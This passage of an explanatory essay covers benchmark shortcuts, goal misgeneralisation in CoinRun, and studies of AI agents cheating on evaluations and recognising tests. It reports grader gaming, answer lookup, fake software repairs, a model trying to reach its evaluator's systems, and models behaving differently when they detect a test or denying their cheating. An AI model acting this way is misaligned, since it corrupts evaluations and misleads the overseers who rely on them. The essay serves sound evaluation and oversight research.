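Asadi and colleagues propose filtering again for each new comparison. Their method, B-Clean, removes every question that at least one of the compared models answered correctly without the image. It removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks. Some of those questions will have been removed because of lucky guesses. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%, of the questions, even if the text contains no cues.

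Filtering also makes the remaining scores hard to interpret. On the filtered version of MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the chance level of 20%. The filter keeps only questions that the model answered wrongly without the image, so a model that ignored the image and repeated its earlier answers would score zero. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute measures. They emphasise that the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. But in both cases the best model stayed the same and the other two swapped places, finishing only about 5 questions apart out of 428 on one benchmark and 10 out of 514 on the other. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

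The filtered set in the *MedQA-MM* study shows similar effects. The researchers kept 1,000 of 4,432 questions after filtering and repairs. Accuracy without the image was 5.2%, far below chance, which suggests that the text of many remaining questions leads models to a wrong answer. Accuracy with the full input was 26.6%, slightly lower than the 28.5% with the image and options but no question. Filtering may also raise the share of faulty questions, because models tend to get those wrong with or without cues. Of the 70 errors the researchers classified on the filtered set, 29 involved a problem with the question or its data, the largest category.

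As with images, removing items can create a new cue. Gururangan and colleagues give an example: if every contradiction containing "no" were deleted, the word would appear mostly in implied and neutral sentences, and a model could learn that "no" rules out a contradiction. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

Builders can also repair an item. Balepur and colleagues describe a question about demonstrating an exothermic reaction, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as options. A model that saw only the options correctly chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle. Using a language model to write new items doesn't by itself avoid the problem. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) found give-away words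 in hypotheses written by language models too.

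## What changes when the tested system can act?

The classifiers and question-answering models described so far could only give an answer. An agent takes a series of actions, such as moves in a game or commands on a computer. It can learn a shortcut in training, as a classifier can, but it can also find a flaw in a test while taking it. It may also behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested.

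### The coin that never moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and training makes those that led to a reward more likely. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which lay at the far right, next to a wall, in every training level. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising one route.

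The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents generally went past it to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had always earned the same reward in training, so the right-hand end of the level was a spurious cue, like the ruler.

A classifier that fails usually gives a wrong answer, but this agent still dodged enemies and jumped over gaps, so someone watching would see skilled play. Its score could also look like partial success. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of the levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so most of these coins were probably just in the agent's path.

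Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation. By their formal definition, the agent must earn little reward in the new setting, and its path $\tau$ must satisfy

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

Here $p_{\text{agt}}$ is the probability of the path averaged over policies that pursue some goal, and $p_{\text{dev}}$ is the same average over policies that pursue none. The researchers calculated both for a small grid world. A policy that walked to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of pursuing a goal. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a route and got stuck when the starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun they inferred the goal from experiments.

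In one of these, they made the wall at the end of the level passable. The agent carried on through it in all 114 cases, so it had learned to go right rather than to go to the wall. But the part of the system that estimates future reward had learned a different cue. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin made no clear difference to them.

Adding exceptions to the training data largely fixed the problem, but this required knowing which cue to vary. When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it much more often. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the researchers placed coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training, and the agent then found them anywhere in the level.

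### How cheating differs from a shortcut

A model cheats on an evaluation when it scores by exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how its designers built it. This closely follows the definition that Hamin and Edelman gave in late 2025 for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They distinguish "solution contamination", in which the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer, from "grader gaming", in which it satisfies the automatic scoring program without doing the intended task.

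The CoinRun agent lost reward when the coin moved, whereas a model that cheats gains points. Cheating also doesn't require a misleading correlation in the training data, because a model can find an answer file it has never seen before. Removing the file would prevent this, but rebalancing the training data would not. However, CAISI's *Background* points out that reinforcement learning can reward unintended solutions, so a model may have learned to look for loopholes during training. That strategy could work on a new test with an entirely different flaw, whereas relying on rulers can help a classifier only if the test images contain them.

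Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, can come much closer to the ruler problem. Suppose training has made a model more cautious whenever a scenario looks artificial. If all the tests look artificial and ordinary use does not, the model will show caution in the tests that it lacks in use. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this dependence on signs of a test "incidental" if it comes from a lack of robustness, as with the ruler, and "strategic" if the model uses those signs to pursue different objectives in different settings. Strategic dependence needs a further explanation because the change in behaviour serves a purpose. But both kinds look the same within the test, so an evaluator cannot distinguish them from the test results.

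### How often do agents cheat?

CAISI used language models to search its old evaluation records for cheating, and people checked each success. The table shows the share of records in which a model solved the task by cheating.

| Benchmark | Form of cheating | Share of records |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Finding published solutions | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Finding later versions of the code | 0.1% |
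| SWE-bench Verified | Passing the tests without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Causing the required effect without using the flaw | 4.8% |

These are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases. The rates also vary by model and task. All five false repairs on SWE-bench Verified came from o4-mini, which made them on 1% of its 498 tasks. The CVE-Bench records cover only 15 tasks, and several models used the same loopholes, so the 4.8% may reflect a few faulty tasks more than the models themselves. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. CAISI found that all 14 models it examined on Cybench had tried to guess an answer without solving the puzzle, and none of the guesses was right.

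Cheating can be rare in one set of records and still have a sizable effect elsewhere. CAISI cites Scale AI, a company that caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

The UK government's AI Security Institute has examined newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview. The institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations, though the published data cover only cybersecurity. Every model in that analysis tried to cheat some of the time. In one case, a faulty set-up had made the task impossible, and the model tried to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

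The British and American results are not directly comparable. UK AISI counts all attempts to cheat, including failed ones, and defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. CAISI's table counts only successes, and a solution can count as cheating even if no rule forbids it and the model had no indication that it was unwelcome. CAISI argues that only the evaluator's intention matters for the validity of a test.

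UK AISI found no clear relationship between capability and cheating. But CAISI also cites researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic who made benchmark tasks impossible to solve honestly and found that more capable models generally cheated more. The design of the tasks may explain the difference. Skill can help a model cheat, but it also reduces the need to cheat when a task is solvable. That second effect disappears on impossible tasks, where cheating is the only way to score.

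### One model, three time horizons

In June, the nonprofit research group METR (2026) showed how much the treatment of cheating can matter when it tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. It is not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains. METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

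Success rates generally fall as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the task length at which they reach 50%. Suppose a model solves 60% of the 8-hour tasks and 30% of the 16-hour tasks without cheating, and cheats successfully on another 30% of the 16-hour tasks. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls from 60% to 30% and reaches 50% at about 10 hours (on a scale where each doubling of length is an equal step). If the evaluator discards the attempts with cheating, the rate at 16 hours is 30 out of 70, or 43%, and the horizon is about 12 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 60% at both lengths, and the horizon is beyond the longest task.

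METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed far more:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks, although no task in the collection takes a person much more than a day. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

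Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model, because the model might have solved the task honestly without the loophole. This happened with Claude Opus 4.6, according to a correction to its system card. Anthropic had found 11 unintended solutions on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. When it removed the leaks and reran those problems, the model still got 8 right, and its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Conversely, any cheating that METR missed would make the 11.3 hours too high.

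METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, but it says the wording of the instructions can affect the rate. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors. Some of these scores came from OpenAI, which also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

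### Can models recognise a test?

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, by Needham and colleagues in 2025, was the first large study of evaluation awareness. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, nine models had to tell tests from real use in 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, split evenly between the two. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83. On transcripts of agents at work, it reached 0.95, compared with 0.996 for two human reviewers. On ordinary chats, the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77 and the reviewers 0.81. The models answered "test" too often, which the AUC doesn't measure. Some of their explanations mentioned formatting or artificial web pages, and the strongest models named particular benchmarks.

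In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement with 746 transcripts and 12 models, including newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript and scored the transcript by the share of "test" answers. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than that company's older ones.

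Li and colleagues also found a spurious cue in measurements of how well models recognise tests. Six models each judged real-use transcripts from all six. Every judge rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and which model had produced a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. A model could therefore seem better at recognising tests because more of the real-use transcripts came from Claude. Replacing up to the last nine messages of each conversation with the judge's own did not remove the effect. Li and colleagues recommend taking real-use transcripts from the same family of models as the judge.

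These experiments ask the model directly, so they do not show whether it would consider the question unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activations of six open models. In each model, the activations in at least one layer separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7. Yet when the models answered 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs gave no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which outputs did. In most of the experiments that artificially strengthened this signal, the models mentioned testing more often, so the signal had some influence on what they wrote. But test prompts also differ from real conversations in style and subject, which may explain part of the separation in the activations.

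### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

As with race in chest X-rays, a model may encode a cue without using it. The most direct evidence of use comes from changing how the model represents the cue internally. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned testing less often and misbehaved more. This is consistent with the model behaving better when it recognises a test, though suppressing those features could also have had other effects.

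*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* cites work by the company Goodfire and UK AISI reporting that newer open models state more often that they are in a test, and that this inflates their measured safety. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports that the effect on safety differs between models.

A research update from Google DeepMind shows that a model can also behave worse when it treats a scenario as artificial. The researchers put Gemini into invented scenarios where it could reach a goal by unethical means, such as falsifying records before an audit. Gemini behaved unethically almost as often when its reasoning clearly described the scenario as artificial as it did overall, but that average combined two opposite tendencies. Unethical actions were rarer than usual when the reasoning mentioned a trap or a safety test, and more common when it mentioned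 a puzzle or a role-play. Google DeepMind acknowledges that this is only a correlation, so the reasoning may not have caused the behaviour.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined whether remarks about being tested affect the answers of another model, Qwen3-32B. The model complied with requests in a safety benchmark 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of ability than when it described a test of safety. The researchers then inserted such remarks into reasoning that had not mentioned a test. Of the 11 remarks, 10 shifted compliance in the expected direction, which suggests that the kind of test described in the reasoning influences the answer, at least in this model.

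It is therefore hard to know in advance whether a test overstates or understates how badly a model will behave in real use.

### Reading transcripts and repairing tasks

The main defence against cheating is to read the transcript, the record of what the model did. UK AISI checks the transcripts for all its published capability evaluations by hand, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has affected the results. CAISI had too many transcripts to check by hand. Its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes language models that score each transcript against a list of known forms of cheating, with an extra category for anything else. These models were more reliable when they were also given the intended solution.

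Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor substitute for checking what it did. In UK AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either, so a reviewer has to judge their actions. With evaluation awareness, there may be no suspicious action to find. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* warns that monitoring a model's output will systematically miss awareness that affects behaviour but never appears in the text.

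Evaluators can also repair the tasks by deleting files that give away the answer, adding hidden checks or cutting off the internet. Each repair can make the test less realistic. For example, the agents in CAISI's tests mostly used the internet to install software, and some consulted documentation, as a human programmer would. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* therefore sets rules by type of test. Coding tests now run offline, while security tests allow software installation and access to a list of approved sites.

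Clearer instructions help too. One of CAISI's old prompts forbade looking up any additional information about a security flaw, although CAISI thought it reasonable to download and inspect the vulnerable program. This put models that obeyed the rule at a disadvantage to models that ignored it. In the new prompt, CAISI permits the download, forbids looking up ready-made attacks, and warns that causing the required effect in some other way will count as failure. Such fixes cover only the loopholes somebody has noticed, and a later model may find others.

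*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists three kinds of remedy for evaluation awareness: making tests more like real use, limiting what models learn about tests in training, and suppressing the awareness itself. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic working environments. But Google DeepMind's researchers find it very hard to provoke worrying behaviour without adding drama or other unnatural details to the scenario.

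Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested is like removing the ruler from a photograph, but it is less clear what else the edit changes. Google DeepMind considers suppression most useful when a model behaves perfectly in a test. If the model then misbehaves after the edit, that is worth reporting even if the edit may have caused it. If a model misbehaves in the test and improves after the edit, that is only weak evidence that it would behave well in use.

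A fall in detected cheating would also be ambiguous. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR might become more worried if future models showed far less misbehaviour, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that tests before release cannot settle whether they have, and that outside evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.
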